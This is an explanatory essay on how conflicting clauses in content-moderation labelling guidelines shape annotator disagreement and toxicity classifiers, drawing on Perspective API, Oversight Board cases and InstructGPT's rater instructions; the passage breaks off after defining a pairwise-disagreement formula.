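# Conflicting labelling guidelines and what annotator disagreement reveals about them

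## How a labelling guideline becomes a classifier's specification

Content moderation means deciding which posts, comments and messages may stay on an online service. Large services receive far more text than people can read, so they leave the first pass to classifiers, which are programs that take text and return a label, such as "toxic" or "not toxic", or a score that somebody later turns into a label. Developers have mostly built these programs by supervised learning, in which people label a large set of examples and a training procedure adjusts the program until its output resembles their labels. These people are called annotators (or raters, in many papers), and their written instructions for choosing labels are the labelling guideline.

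A labelling guideline consists of clauses. Each clause is a rule that gives a condition and the label that follows from it, such as "if the comment threatens someone, label it toxic." A clause conflict occurs when two clauses apply to the same comment but require different labels, and no rule settles which one prevails. Each annotator then has to decide alone, so annotators usually disagree even though none of them has made a mistake. Disagreement has many other causes too, so it takes care to interpret. Following one classifier from its policy to its scores shows why a clause conflict matters to the finished classifier.

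### One classifier, from policy to score

Perspective API is a free service that scores text for toxicity. Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, has run it since 2017 and will close it on 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, put its peak load at 500 million requests a day and found 241 papers that use or study it. Their review is critical, but they acknowledge that Jigsaw published far more about its tool than its closed competitors did about theirs, which is partly why its faults are so visible.

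Jigsaw's policy is a single sentence that defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is "likely to make people leave a discussion". Most readers would expect a toxic comment to meet both conditions. Hartmann and colleagues compared this definition with the annotation scheme, part of which is public, and found that under the scheme either condition is enough. If two friends trade insults under a football report and everybody enjoys it, the comments are rude but nobody leaves. If a commenter courteously describes an abattoir in detail under a recipe, everyone might leave even though the comment isn't rude. Both cases can count as toxic under the annotation scheme, although neither meets the published definition.

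Conversation AI, the research initiative behind the models, describes the score as similarity to comments that people have called toxic "or likely to make them leave a conversation", which is closer to the scheme than to the definition. The wording also varies in smaller ways. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* has "someone" in place of "people". *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (2021) checked Perspective's scores against labels from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and gave those workers a version with "may make you leave". Changing "people" to "you" means annotators judge how they themselves would react instead of predicting how strangers would.

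*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) asked annotators to label comments using a template from earlier work on toxicity, which offers four answers: very toxic, toxic, unsure and not toxic. These answers don't record the annotator's reason. If one annotator chose "toxic" because the comment was rude and another chose it because she expected readers to leave, nobody could tell from their identical labels which condition each had applied.

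The annotators' answers then have to be combined into one label per comment. A common method is majority vote, which keeps the answer that most annotators chose and discards the others. *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* did this with three workers per tweet and took the winning answer as "ground truth". Perspective's developers keep more of the information. According to *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023), between 3 and 10 raters labelled each comment, and the training label is the share who found it toxic, so 6 raters out of 10 give 0.6. Bhandari (2023), in *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, describes the same practice and contrasts it with majority vote. *TIDE* (2023), whose labelling follows Perspective's process on this point, still loses some information because it discards the "not sure"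 answers and counts both "toxic" and "very toxic" as 1.

The share of annotators who applied a label holds more information than a majority vote, but it is still ambiguous. If ten people label a comment and the result is 0.6, they may all have found it borderline, with six leaning one way and four the other. Or six may have read the two conditions as "either" and four as "both", with each group sure of its reading. Pairwise disagreement, the share of annotator pairs who give the item different labels, is the same in both cases, at 24 pairs out of 45, or 53 per cent. To begin to tell the cases apart, one would need the individual labels across many comments. Jigsaw published individual labels for one of its collections, Civil Comments, as VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reported. Many datasets include only the combined label.

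The training procedure receives only pairs: a text *x* and its combined label *y*. It searches for the function *f* that makes the average penalty for the gap between *f(x)* and *y* as small as possible. For the penalties in common use (squared error and cross-entropy) the best possible answer has a simple form:

*f(x)* = E[*y* | *x*]

In words, the ideal score for a text is the average label of texts like it. Neither the policy nor the guideline appears in the formula, so they affect the model only through their effect on the annotators' labels. If the annotators applied "either", a model that fits their labels perfectly will also apply "either", whatever definition its users have read. Rewriting the definition doesn't change the model until somebody relabels the data and trains it again, and Palla, Redondo García and colleagues at Spotify (2025) note in *Policy-as-Prompt* that relabelling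 old data after a revision is often impractical. They also observe that a large volume of labelled examples smooths out annotators' occasional misreadings. This is true of random errors, but not of a misreading that most annotators share or one that the guideline itself invites.

The phrase "texts like it" in the formula creates two problems. First, Perspective scores a short text by itself, without the speaker, the target or the rest of the conversation, so the model could not have used the fact that the two men insulting each other were friends, even if the annotators had known it. Second, texts can resemble each other in ways that no clause mentions. Jigsaw's early model scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* recounts that Jigsaw had already audited the raters' labels for accuracy, and that a second audit found the cause, which was that most training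 comments containing identity terms for race, religion and gender were labelled toxic. Presumably no clause told annotators to treat the naming of an identity as toxic, but the labels taken together amounted to that rule.

Ordinary testing would not expose such a gap between the annotation scheme and the policy. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) cites an AUC of 0.97 for Perspective's toxicity model, which means that, given one comment labelled toxic and one not, the model scores the toxic one higher 97 per cent of the time. But Hartmann and colleagues point out that the labels in toxicity benchmarks usually come from the same annotation scheme as the training labels, so a high score shows that a model follows the scheme, not necessarily that it follows the policy. Perspective does much less well when compared with other people's judgements. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity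 of Perspectives* found that only half of the participants agreed when Perspective rated content 90 per cent likely to be toxic. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that Perspective's scores matched some annotators' ratings better than others'; on anti-Black posts, it underestimated toxicity in much the same way as annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs.

Users want a yes-or-no answer, so they apply a cut-off to the model's score. This discards whatever information the score still held about annotator disagreement. *RealToxicityPrompts* counted a text as toxic above 0.5, and other researchers have used 0.7.

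### When disagreement counts as a fault

Perspective's annotators disagreed with each other. It is hard to say whether they should have, because that depends on what the people who set the task wanted from them. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two aims. In prescriptive labelling, annotators apply one written standard and set their own opinions aside, which is what a platform needs if it wants its content policy enforced. In descriptive labelling, annotators give their own opinions, and the differences between them are part of what the researcher wants to learn. A sociologist studying how far people differ over what is hateful needs labels of this second kind.

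A prescriptive guideline is supposed to fix one answer for every item. If two annotators differ, either someone misapplied the guideline or it failed to fix the answer, and both problems need repair. Röttger and colleagues call such disagreement "a call to action". In descriptive labelling, the same split may be a true difference of belief, which is what the researcher wanted, or a misclick, and without a standard to check the answers against, the researcher can't be sure which. Agreement scores then show at best how subjective the task is, and are not a reliable measure of label quality. Searching for conflicts between clauses therefore only makes sense for prescriptive labels, since descriptive annotators never had to apply the rules.

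Many datasets fall between the descriptive and prescriptive approaches. Röttger and colleagues ranked 11 English-language collections of hate speech and other abuse from most descriptive to most prescriptive. They judged three to be strongly descriptive and only two strongly prescriptive. Two more fitted neither aim. In one of these, annotators received 11 fine-grained criteria for hate speech, but one criterion was whether a post used a "problematic" hashtag, which annotators had to decide for themselves. Jigsaw's one-sentence definition has the same weakness, because "rude" and "likely" leave most of the judging to the annotator. Bhandari advises anyone building a moderation system to choose prescriptive labelling, with precise rules and reference examples for edge cases.

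### Sixty annotators and the same 200 posts

Röttger and colleagues ran an experiment to test how much difference a detailed guideline makes. They recruited 60 annotators in the UK through Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. Every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts, in the same order, as hateful or not hateful. The posts came from an older hate-speech corpus in which three annotators had labelled each post. Röttger and colleagues chose only posts on which those three had split two to one, and in half of these the majority had chosen hateful.

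Only the instructions differed between the groups. One group was asked "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and told to give their own opinion. Another received detailed guidelines and had to say whether the post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group got the question about criteria with a one-sentence definition of hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group or its members for belonging to it. The experimenters measured raw agreement and κ (kappa), which corrects for agreement by chance, so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give.

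| Instructions | Average agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Own opinion | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.50% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.72% | 0.78 |

Surprisingly, the definition of hate speech in the middle row, phrased as a criterion, produced no more agreement than asking people how they felt. The two groups also did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about, and Röttger and colleagues infer that annotators with little instruction fall back on their own views. This is relevant to Perspective, whose public definition is about as long as the control group's. With the detailed guidelines, untrained crowd workers agreed on nearly everything, even though the experimenters had picked the posts for being contentious.

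In the prompts as printed, the group with detailed guidelines was also told to judge objectively and disregard their feelings, while the control group was not. This instruction could explain part of the jump from 0.15 to 0.78. It is unlikely to explain much of it, but the experiment cannot rule that out. Because of how the posts were selected, the three values are useful for comparing the groups, but they are a poor measure of agreement on everyday traffic, where many posts are easy.

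A κ of 0.78 shows that people can apply a written standard consistently, but not that the standard is a good one. A guideline with the single clause "label every post that contains a question mark hateful" would push κ close to 1. High agreement also doesn't prove that the clauses are consistent with each other. Annotators may all resolve a conflict in the same way, for instance by following whichever clause comes first, and then their labels agree perfectly even though the clauses contradict each other. A conflict can also be too rare to notice. Suppose two clauses conflict on 4 of the 200 posts and the 20 annotators split evenly on each. On those four posts 53 per cent of pairs disagree, but this adds only about one percentage point to the average disagreement over the whole set, so a team that looked only at the overall figure would miss the conflict.

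### The question changes the labels and the model

The wording of the question can change the labels even when the rule stays the same. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested two ways of labelling that should logically be equivalent. They invented four simple codes, covering office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and discussion forum comments. The comment code forbids threats, obscene language, and negative remarks about race, gender, religion and similar characteristics. Some participants never saw the code and answered only whether each of these three features was present. The experimenters counted a comment as a violation if a participant said yes to any of them. Other participants read the code and answered directly whether the comment broke it. Each code had 2,000 items, and 20 people labelled every item under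 each condition.

People found fewer violations when asked about the rule than when asked about separate features. The gap averaged less than 8 percentage points for comments and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. It did not arise just because three separate questions give a participant three chances to say yes. When the experimenters compared the features one at a time, people were more likely to call 11 of the 12 features across the four codes present if they had not been told what depended on the answer. Extra context did not close the gap. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that participants gave the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer might harm somebody. The codes contain no instruction to do so, so the participants seem to have added this leniency themselves, and the labels reflect it as well as the written rule.

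The experimenters trained classifiers on the feature labels and on the rule labels, then tested them against people's direct judgements of violation. Models trained on the feature labels were less accurate and flagged too many items. Across the four codes, the average loss of accuracy was as large as the loss from corrupting 20 to 40 per cent of the training labels. For comments, replacing a smaller language model with a larger one, both trained on the feature labels, improved accuracy by 2.12 per cent, while switching the smaller model to the rule labels improved it by 5.54 per cent. Results for comments varied a good deal from run to run, however.

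The test does favour one side. The experimenters took the direct judgements as the correct answers, so a model trained on direct judgements had an advantage from the start. An operator who wanted the code applied to the letter, with no benefit of the doubt, could reasonably prefer the feature labels. What the study establishes is that the two procedures specify different classifiers, and that somebody has to choose between them. (Its vocabulary invites confusion. Balagopalan and colleagues call their feature questions "descriptive", but they do not mean requests for personal opinion, and in their terms both of the Röttger paradigms count as descriptive.)

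### When the model reads the policy itself

So far, the guideline has acted on the classifier through people, but a developer can now paste the policy and the item to be labelled into a large language model's prompt and ask for a label. Meta's Llama Guard, from 2023, takes a list of safety categories in this way. In 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that takes a developer's written policy and returns a label with an explanation. The same year, Palla and colleagues named the general practice "policy-as-prompt". It is attractive because developers can change the policy by editing the text, whereas the older method needed new labels and a new round of training. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) report in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that such models do not yet run widely on their own, but they expect their use to spread.

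A guideline is only partly a specification for a model labeller, a language model that receives the guideline and labels items under it. The model applies the text directly, but rewording the same policy can change its labels. Palla and colleagues took 2,115 requests for music playlists, which human moderators had sorted into policy categories, and had GPT-4o-mini sort them using differently phrased versions of the same policy. A version with bullet points and sections gave the highest accuracy and a wordy one the lowest. Two other versions, one with altered punctuation and one with tighter phrasing, had nearly equal accuracy (0.7890 and 0.7897) but produced different labels for some requests. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even then, and newer ones may be more consistent, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, average accuracy, like a κ for a whole dataset, can hide a change in the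 rule applied to particular items.

The policy is also only one of the instructions the model receives. Neumann and colleagues describe a stack of prompts in which the developer's instructions take priority over those of the companies and people who use the model. If a moderation clause conflicts with a higher-priority instruction, the model is supposed to follow that instruction, which the clause's author may never see.

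Palla and colleagues note that developers often compare a model's decisions with human labels to find out whether a policy prompt works as intended. The people who made those labels also had a guideline to apply, so the same document may be used twice, first by annotators labelling the test items and then by the model each time it labels a new one. If two of its clauses conflict, the annotators' unstated choices between them affect the labels the model is tested against, and the model resolves the conflict separately when it labels a new item. If the model answers only once, it returns a single label, so the conflict doesn't show up as disagreement, as it would have among twenty annotators.

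## The ways guideline clauses conflict

Annotators who struggle with a guideline often call it contradictory when it is only incomplete or badly worded. Each fault needs a different fix, so defining them separately helps.

### Conflicts, gaps and vague terms

For any comment *x*, an annotator could in principle go through the whole guideline and collect the labels of all the clauses that apply:

*L(x)* = {label of clause *i* : the condition of clause *i* holds for *x*}

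*L(x)* is the set of labels assigned to comment *x* by the clauses whose conditions it meets. If *L(x)* contains one label, the guideline fixes the answer. If it is empty, the guideline has a gap. If it contains two labels, the clauses conflict unless a precedence rule determines which one prevails. The conflict set of two clauses with different labels consists of all the comments that meet both conditions. Vague terms leave annotators unsure whether a condition holds, so they can't tell which labels belong in *L(x)*.

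Writers on medicine and law make similar distinctions. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) counts two recommendations as conflicting if, for at least one subject they share, one allows what the other prohibits. In Rodríguez's summary, the legal theorists Alchourrón and Bulygin say that a system of norms has a normative gap when it provides no solution for a case.

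Here is a small guideline for comments under news stories. It has no precedence rule.

- A: A comment that contains a slur is toxic.
- B: A comment that quotes abuse in order to report or condemn it is not toxic.
- C: An insult to a person is toxic.
- D: Harsh criticism of a public official is not toxic.

Suppose a woman comments under a local story to complain that somebody has painted a slur on the bus shelter, and she spells out the word. Her comment is clearly toxic under clause A, because it contains a slur, and clearly not toxic under clause B, because she is quoting abuse to report it. One annotator may choose "toxic" because clause A has no exceptions, while another chooses "not toxic" because she takes B to be the exception. Even if A always overrode B, B would still exempt comments that quote abuse without a slur, such as "My boss called me an idiot in front of customers", which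 would otherwise be toxic under clause C. The second annotator would therefore not be quite right to argue that B is pointless unless it overrides A.

The comment "The transport minister is a spineless liar and his new timetable proves it" insults a person, which makes it toxic under C, and harshly criticises an official, which makes it not toxic under D. The argument from pointlessness is stronger here. If C always overrode D, then D could change the outcome only for criticism that contains a slur, and surely nobody wrote it for that. So presumably its author wanted officials to put up with some insults. But guideline authors also write clauses as reminders, and D may only be a reminder that criticism is not toxic in itself. On that reading, the comment is still toxic because "spineless liar" is an insult. Annotators can't work out from four lines which reading the author meant.

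A and C both lead to "toxic", so they cannot conflict, and neither can B and D. The four pairs that can conflict are A with B, A with D, C with B, and C with D.

| Comment | Clauses that apply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A complaint that spells out the slur on the bus shelter | A, B | Conflict |
| "The transport minister is a spineless liar and his new timetable proves it" | C, D | Conflict |
| "My boss called me an idiot in front of customers" | B, C | Conflict |
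| "Somebody should burn your car tonight" | None | Gap |
| "Your cousin has the charm of a parking meter" | Perhaps C | Unclear, because "insult" is vague |

The threat to burn the car falls into a gap because no clause covers threats. Strictly speaking, so does "lovely photo". Most guidelines handle harmless comments with a default, often unwritten, that anything no clause covers is not toxic. This default closes every gap, but it mislabels the threat. It also doesn't resolve conflicts, where clauses give the same comment different labels.

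Reading the clauses alone is often not enough to find a conflict. "Contains a slur" and "quotes abuse" don't look contradictory until somebody thinks of a comment that does both. *Conflict-Free Policy Languages for Probabilistic ML Predicates* (2026), which deals with rules that act on the output of classifiers, similarly distinguishes faults that software can detect from the rules alone, such as one condition always implying another, from "probable conflicts", in which two conditions hold together on a non-trivial share of real inputs. Finding probable conflicts requires real inputs. Clauses can also overlap without conflicting. In *Beyond Similarity* (2026), a model sorts pairs of rules into duplicates, overlaps, conflicts and other relations, and is instructed to choose "conflict" only if following both rules would lead to incompatible behaviour. A slur aimed at a person falls under both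 A and C, but an annotator can follow both without difficulty.

### A rule and its exception

Many guidelines ban something and then exempt part of it. A guideline that bans slurs, for example, may allow them in quotation, in teaching, and when reclaimed by people they were once used against. Whether the rule and the exception conflict depends on how the guideline's wording connects them.

The best public records of such problems come from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions and can overturn them. One of its early cases, *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, concerned a Brazilian user who posted a picture on Instagram in October 2020 to raise awareness of breast cancer. Five of the eight photographs in the picture showed uncovered female nipples. A classifier trained to detect nudity removed the post.

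Two documents applied to the post. Facebook's Community Standard banned uncovered female nipples "except" in certain contexts, including breast cancer awareness. The word "except" establishes which clause takes precedence, so an annotator with only this document would face no conflict. Instagram's own Community Guidelines banned some photos of female nipples and exempted only post-mastectomy scarring and active breastfeeding. They linked to Facebook's standard, but the Oversight Board found that nobody had explained to users how the two documents related or which took precedence. Facebook told the Board that its Community Standards also applied on Instagram.

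An outsider could not have resolved this conflict by common sense. The legal maxim that a more specific rule overrides a more general one could favor either rule here, because Facebook's standard was more specific about breast cancer and Instagram's guidelines were more specific to Instagram.

The documents clearly conflict, but that probably didn't cause the removal, since the classifier had failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese at the top of the image. Meta later improved the wording, and the version of Instagram's guidelines that the Board quoted in January 2023 lists breast cancer awareness among the exceptions. Even so, Meta's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content Bundle* (2025) covers fifteen more posts about the disease that Meta removed, then reconsidered after the Board raised them. People and classifiers can still misapply guidelines after a conflict in the text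 is removed.

### Overlapping categories

Conflicts also arise when annotators must choose one category and an item belongs in two. Bhandari describes a collection of tweets from 2018 whose labels were "abusive", "hateful", "normal" and "spam". A tweet that abuses someone for her religion is both abusive and hateful. The overlap would do no harm if annotators could choose both labels, but if the form accepts only one, each annotator has to decide which category matters more. The labels would then split even among annotators who agree on everything about the tweet.

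Separate policies can overlap in the same way. The Oversight Board's *Gender identity and nudity* (2023) concerned two Instagram posts by a transgender and non-binary couple who were raising money for one partner's chest surgery. In both pictures, tape or hands covered the nipples. Meta's nudity policy permits topless photos if the nipples are covered. However, the internal list of "sexually suggestive poses" for its sexual solicitation policy included bare female breasts covered by hands or objects. The Board concluded that Meta treated the same content as sexual under one policy but not under the other.

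The two policies don't necessarily conflict about what to do with the post. If a post has to satisfy every policy, "permitted" under the nudity policy means only that this policy gives no reason to remove it, and the solicitation policy may still give one. Clause D could be read in the same two ways. But an annotator who has to record whether a picture is sexual will get a different answer depending on which policy she opens first.

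Reviewers reached different outcomes on both posts. Human moderators cleared the first post after three separate user reports, and another reviewer removed it after a fourth. Human reviewers cleared the second post twice before a further review led to its removal. The Board took this as a sign that moderators lacked clear rules. But Meta could not explain why the reviewers had found solicitation, so it is unclear from the record which clause, if any, caused the disagreement.

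### Definitions and the examples beside them

The second problem with the solicitation policy was that Meta's internal guidance covered much more than the public definition. The public definition of implicit solicitation required an offer or request for something sexual, together with a suggestive element such as a pose. The internal guidance gave moderators a list of what counted as an offer. The list was meant to give instances of the definition, but it included links to social media profiles and to subscription sites such as Patreon.

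Meta gave the Oversight Board the example of a model who poses in a way that a reviewer finds suggestive and tags the photographer to give credit. The pose meets one criterion and the tag meets the other, so a reviewer who works through the list removes the picture. Meta agreed that such a post breaks no rule, because the model does not intend to solicit sex. It blamed "an overly-technical application" of its guidance, which is somewhat unfair to the reviewers, since Meta wrote the list and described its list of poses as exhaustive.

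A toxicity guideline from OpenAI contains a smaller contradiction of the same type. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and includes the instructions for the people who judged its output. In one task, they read the start of a sentence and the model's continuation, rated both for toxicity, and rated "continuity", meaning how plausible the continuation was. The instructions begin by setting a scale from 0 to 2 for all these ratings, but later define continuity on a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 is an excellent continuation. An example of how to rank two plausible continuations then gives both a continuity score of 2.

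A 2 is nearly the worst score on the scale from 1 to 7 but the best on the scale from 0 to 2. Presumably somebody changed the scale and forgot to update the opening and the example. The rating form may have offered only one of the scales, in which case the mistake did little damage. But an annotator working from the text alone would have had to choose between the definition and the example.

When examples conflict with the rest of a guideline, annotators probably follow the examples more often than guideline writers expect. Bhandari cites Parmar and colleagues (2023), who found that crowd workers reproduce recurring patterns from the examples in their instructions in the data they produce. That finding is not directly about contradictory instructions, but it suggests that people rely heavily on examples.

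### Public policies and internal instructions

Large platforms publish one set of rules for users and give moderators another, longer set. The two can gradually diverge without anybody noticing, because users can't see the moderators' version.

The clearest case is the Oversight Board's *Öcalan's isolation*, from 2021. Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the militant Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), has been imprisoned in Turkey since 1999. Facebook removed content expressing "support or praise" for people on its list of dangerous individuals, which included him. In 2017, partly because of concern about his solitary confinement, the company wrote internal guidance that allowed people to discuss such prisoners' conditions. It failed to carry the guidance over when it moved to a new review system in 2018. The text remained in a training annex, where moderators were unlikely to find it.

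Three years later, an Instagram user in the United States called for a conversation about ending Öcalan's isolation. One moderator removed the post, judging it a call to support him and the PKK, and a second moderator agreed. Facebook found the lost guidance only while preparing its case for the Board, and then restored the post. It could not say how many other posts it had removed in the meantime. According to Engadget's *Facebook restores policy it 'lost' three years ago*, Facebook later put the guidance back.

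The two moderators agreed because neither was working with the exception, so a search for disagreement would have missed this post. The mistake may also have spread to classifiers, and the Oversight Board recommended that Facebook update them where necessary to exclude training data that came from such errors. The vagueness of "support" also contributed, since Facebook's public standard did not define the term until June 2021. The Board thought the post should have stayed up even without the 2017 guidance, because a call to discuss someone's imprisonment is not support for his cause.

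Companies sometimes deliberately withhold an exception from ordinary moderators. The Oversight Board's *Images of Partially Nude Indigenous Women* (2025) dealt with four posts. Meta's public policy has no exception for such images, but unpublished guidelines let its policy specialists allow them where the nudity is a socially accepted custom. Ordinary reviewers cannot grant this exception, so someone has to escalate the post to the specialists. Nobody escalated two posts about the Himba people of Namibia, and Meta removed both. Two reviewers correctly found that a German newspaper's photograph of a woman who appeared to belong to Ethiopia's Karo people also broke the rule, but the newspaper's account qualified for additional review and the picture stayed up. The Board overturned all three decisions, with a minority dissenting on the newspaper's picture.

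A post can therefore receive different answers under the public rule and the unpublished exception, depending on the level of review. A dataset that mixes the decisions of ordinary reviewers and specialists would contain both. Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Datasheet codebook for dataset annotation* that people who document a dataset of online abuse should state the platform's moderation policy and whether the annotators' instructions follow it. That would not reveal an unpublished exception.

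### Old wording and new

When a company revises a clause, labels made under the old version can conflict with labels made under the new one. A moderator who has only the current text faces no conflict, because the new version normally replaces the old. On 14 May 2025, Meta changed its ban on "uncovered female nipples" to a ban on "visible female nipples". On a plain reading, a photograph of a woman in a transparent top falls outside the old wording, because the top covers her, and inside the new one. If a team keeps its old labels and adds new ones, two nearly identical photographs may have different labels, even though each label was correct when an annotator chose it.

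The exceptions changed too. The policy that the Board quoted in 2023 allowed uncovered nipples in breastfeeding, protest, and medical or health contexts. The version in force after the 2025 update still allows the medical images, but Meta attaches a warning that the content may be sensitive. A photograph that an annotator once marked as allowed therefore now needs a different mark.

Guidelines change during small projects as well. The InstructGPT researchers report that they revised their instructions as they came to understand what they wanted to measure, and amended passages that were "confusing or inconsistent". This is good practice, but anyone who later uses the labels needs to know which version each annotator followed.

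### Two aims in one project

The same researchers wanted InstructGPT's answers to be helpful, truthful and harmless. These aims are usually compatible, but they can conflict. If a user asks a dangerous question, for example, a full answer may be harmful and a refusal may be useless. The researchers ranked helpfulness to the user first while annotators labelled the training data, but ranked truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

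The training and evaluation guidelines were each internally consistent, but they ranked their criteria in different orders. A response labelled "better" in training could therefore be labelled "worse" in evaluation, and pooling the two sets of labels would mix answers to different questions. The researchers disclosed the difference and said they were exploring ways to train the model to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in some cases, particularly by refusing.

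The evaluation instructions attempt a precedence rule with conditions. In most cases annotators should prefer the more truthful and harmless output, but they should prefer the more helpful one if it is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task is not in a "high stakes domain" such as medical or legal advice. Suppose a user asks how to remove a wasps' nest from under a roof. One output gives full instructions but forgets to mention ladder safety, while the other only recommends calling a professional. Under the training order, annotators should prefer the first output. Under the evaluation order, the choice depends on whether the omission is slight and whether the task counts as high stakes, and two careful annotators could differ on either point. The precedence rule settles the conflict between the aims, but it relies on vague terms, so some of the disagreement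 will move to how annotators interpret them.

For borderline cases, the instructions then tell annotators to consider which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant, and finally to use their best judgement. All 19 annotators who answered a survey agreed that it was clear what they were supposed to do. This reflects well on the working relationship, but people can feel sure of an instruction that their colleagues read differently.

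### Why conflicts accumulate

Guideline clauses usually come into conflict by accident, when someone adds an exception for one awkward case and compares it only with the rule that caused the trouble. The Oversight Board observed that Meta's exceptions on female nipples had grown substantially over time and would probably keep growing. By 2023 moderators had at least 18 further internal factors to consider. They might have to judge the sex and then the gender of the person in a picture, whether it was taken before or after an operation, which operation it was, and what scarring was visible. For mastectomies, "scarring" included the area where the tissue had been, even if no scar could be seen. In doubtful cases, Meta's default was to apply the stricter rules for female nudity. This helps when a moderator can't tell what a picture shows, but not when the content is clear and two exceptions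 lead to different outcomes.

The number of possible conflicts in a guideline grows faster than the number of clauses. A guideline with *t* clauses that lead to "toxic" and *n* that lead to "not toxic" has *t* × *n* pairs that might conflict. Clauses A to D give four pairs. Twenty clauses of each type give 400, and one more exception adds twenty. Most of these pairs will never apply to the same comment, but someone has to check them to find out which do. *Beyond Similarity* reduces the work by comparing only rules that share a category tag. This is sensible for a large collection, but it can miss a conflict between rules that different people have tagged differently, as they might well do with nudity and solicitation.

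In many projects, no single person is in a position to check the guidelines for conflicts. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 experts at six companies and four research institutes about labelling road scenes for driver assistance and self-driving cars. The carmaker's requirements may pass through several suppliers before they reach annotators, and one interviewee described instructions arriving "incomplete or altered". Another said that in-house labelling teams tend to settle details in meetings and soon forget them. An annotation expert reported frequently revising clients' guidelines, and argued that nobody should have to read 140 pages to understand a guideline.

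Their examples also include related faults. One project's list of categories, taken from the United States, had a gap because it did not include trams. Another project asked annotators to mark "relevant" pedestrians without strictly defining the word, and the annotators interpreted it differently. Annotators also disagreed over whether a vehicle was a car, a truck or a van, though it is hard to tell from the interview whether the categories overlapped or just had unclear boundaries.

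Saeeda and colleagues' findings come from interviews about data annotation for driving, so they may not apply to toxicity labelling and can't establish how common these problems are. The study also groups unclear, complex and contradictory guidelines under "ambiguous instructions", so it gives no separate count of contradictions. It is useful here because it explains how a contradiction can survive. The person who knows why a clause exists may work for a different company from the person who adds the next one, and the annotator who has to apply both clauses may never meet either of them.

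Shorter guidelines would be easier to check, but every clause an author deletes may leave a gap where annotators have to improvise again. One interviewee pointed out that nobody can write explicit rules for situations nobody has foreseen. A guideline is often long because its writers tried to answer questions that annotators had asked.

Quality control can also remove evidence of problems in the guidelines. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) tests how well AI models apply moderation policies to images with text. When its annotators disagreed, an adjudicator went back to the policy and looked for an interpretation that the text and the image would support. If there was none, for instance because the policy was ambiguous, the adjudicator removed the case. This is reasonable because a test needs correct answers, but the removed cases are the ones that the policy's writers would most need to see.

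## How a clause conflict shows in the labels

An annotator has to label a comment even when it falls under two conflicting clauses. Since the guideline doesn't rank the clauses, she has to rank them herself, and she rarely has a reason to tell anyone. Her unstated ranking is a private precedence. If she decides once that the ban on slurs (clause A) outweighs the exemption for quoted abuse (clause B), she will probably decide the same way again, because reconsidering the question for every comment would be slow. If a colleague has settled just as firmly on B, the two of them will disagree about nearly every comment that quotes a slur in order to report it, and seldom about anything else.

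### Slips and private rules

Annotators also disagree because they misclick or stop paying attention. If one of ten annotators slips on a comment, the labels split nine to one, and the person in the minority changes from comment to comment. When annotators privately decide which of two conflicting clauses takes precedence, the group often splits more evenly, and the same people take the same side each time.

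Annotators can disagree about a comment even when its meaning is clear. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025), which concerns judging whether one sentence follows from another, notes that annotators can diverge over unambiguous sentences if the instructions are imprecise or leave out edge cases. Similarly, annotators can disagree about how to label the comment from the woman who spelled out the slur on the bus shelter, even though nobody doubts what she wrote or why.

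*Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026), written for people who label Chinese court decisions, tells annotators to follow the final text strictly and not to introduce "personal rules". This is sensible advice when the text determines the label, but an annotator can't follow it when two clauses conflict, because any label she chooses depends on her own ranking of the clauses.

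Two conflicting clauses offer only two labels, so five annotators who each follow one of the clauses can never give five different answers. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a project in which five annotators labelled each item, and all five chose different labels only about 1 per cent of the time. The paper infers that unclear guidelines were not the main cause of disagreement, since they would have produced much more random divergence. That is a fair test for instructions so vague that everybody guesses, but it would miss a clause conflict. The paper also reports that the remaining disagreements were concentrated in specific boundary cases, a pattern that a clause conflict would produce, as would several other things.

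None of these works observed annotators choosing between two clauses, so it is plausible but unproven that each annotator consistently favours one clause over the other. Some may decide case by case, or change their minds halfway through. These habits leave different patterns in the labels, which can be seen only if each annotator's individual answers were kept.

### How to measure disagreement

Pairwise disagreement is easy to work out from the counts. If *n* people label item *i*, and *n*ᵢₖ of them choose label *k*, then the disagreement on that item is

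*d*ᵢ = 1 − Σₖ *n*ᵢₖ(*n*ᵢₖ − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

The fraction is the share of annotator pairs who agree. If six out of ten annotators call a comment toxic, the fraction is (6 × 5 + 4 × 3) / (10 × 9), or 0.467, so the disagreement, *d*ᵢ, is 0.533. The observed disagreement, *D*ₒ, is the average of *d*ᵢ over all items, and the observed agreement, *A*ₒ, is 1 − *D*ₒ.

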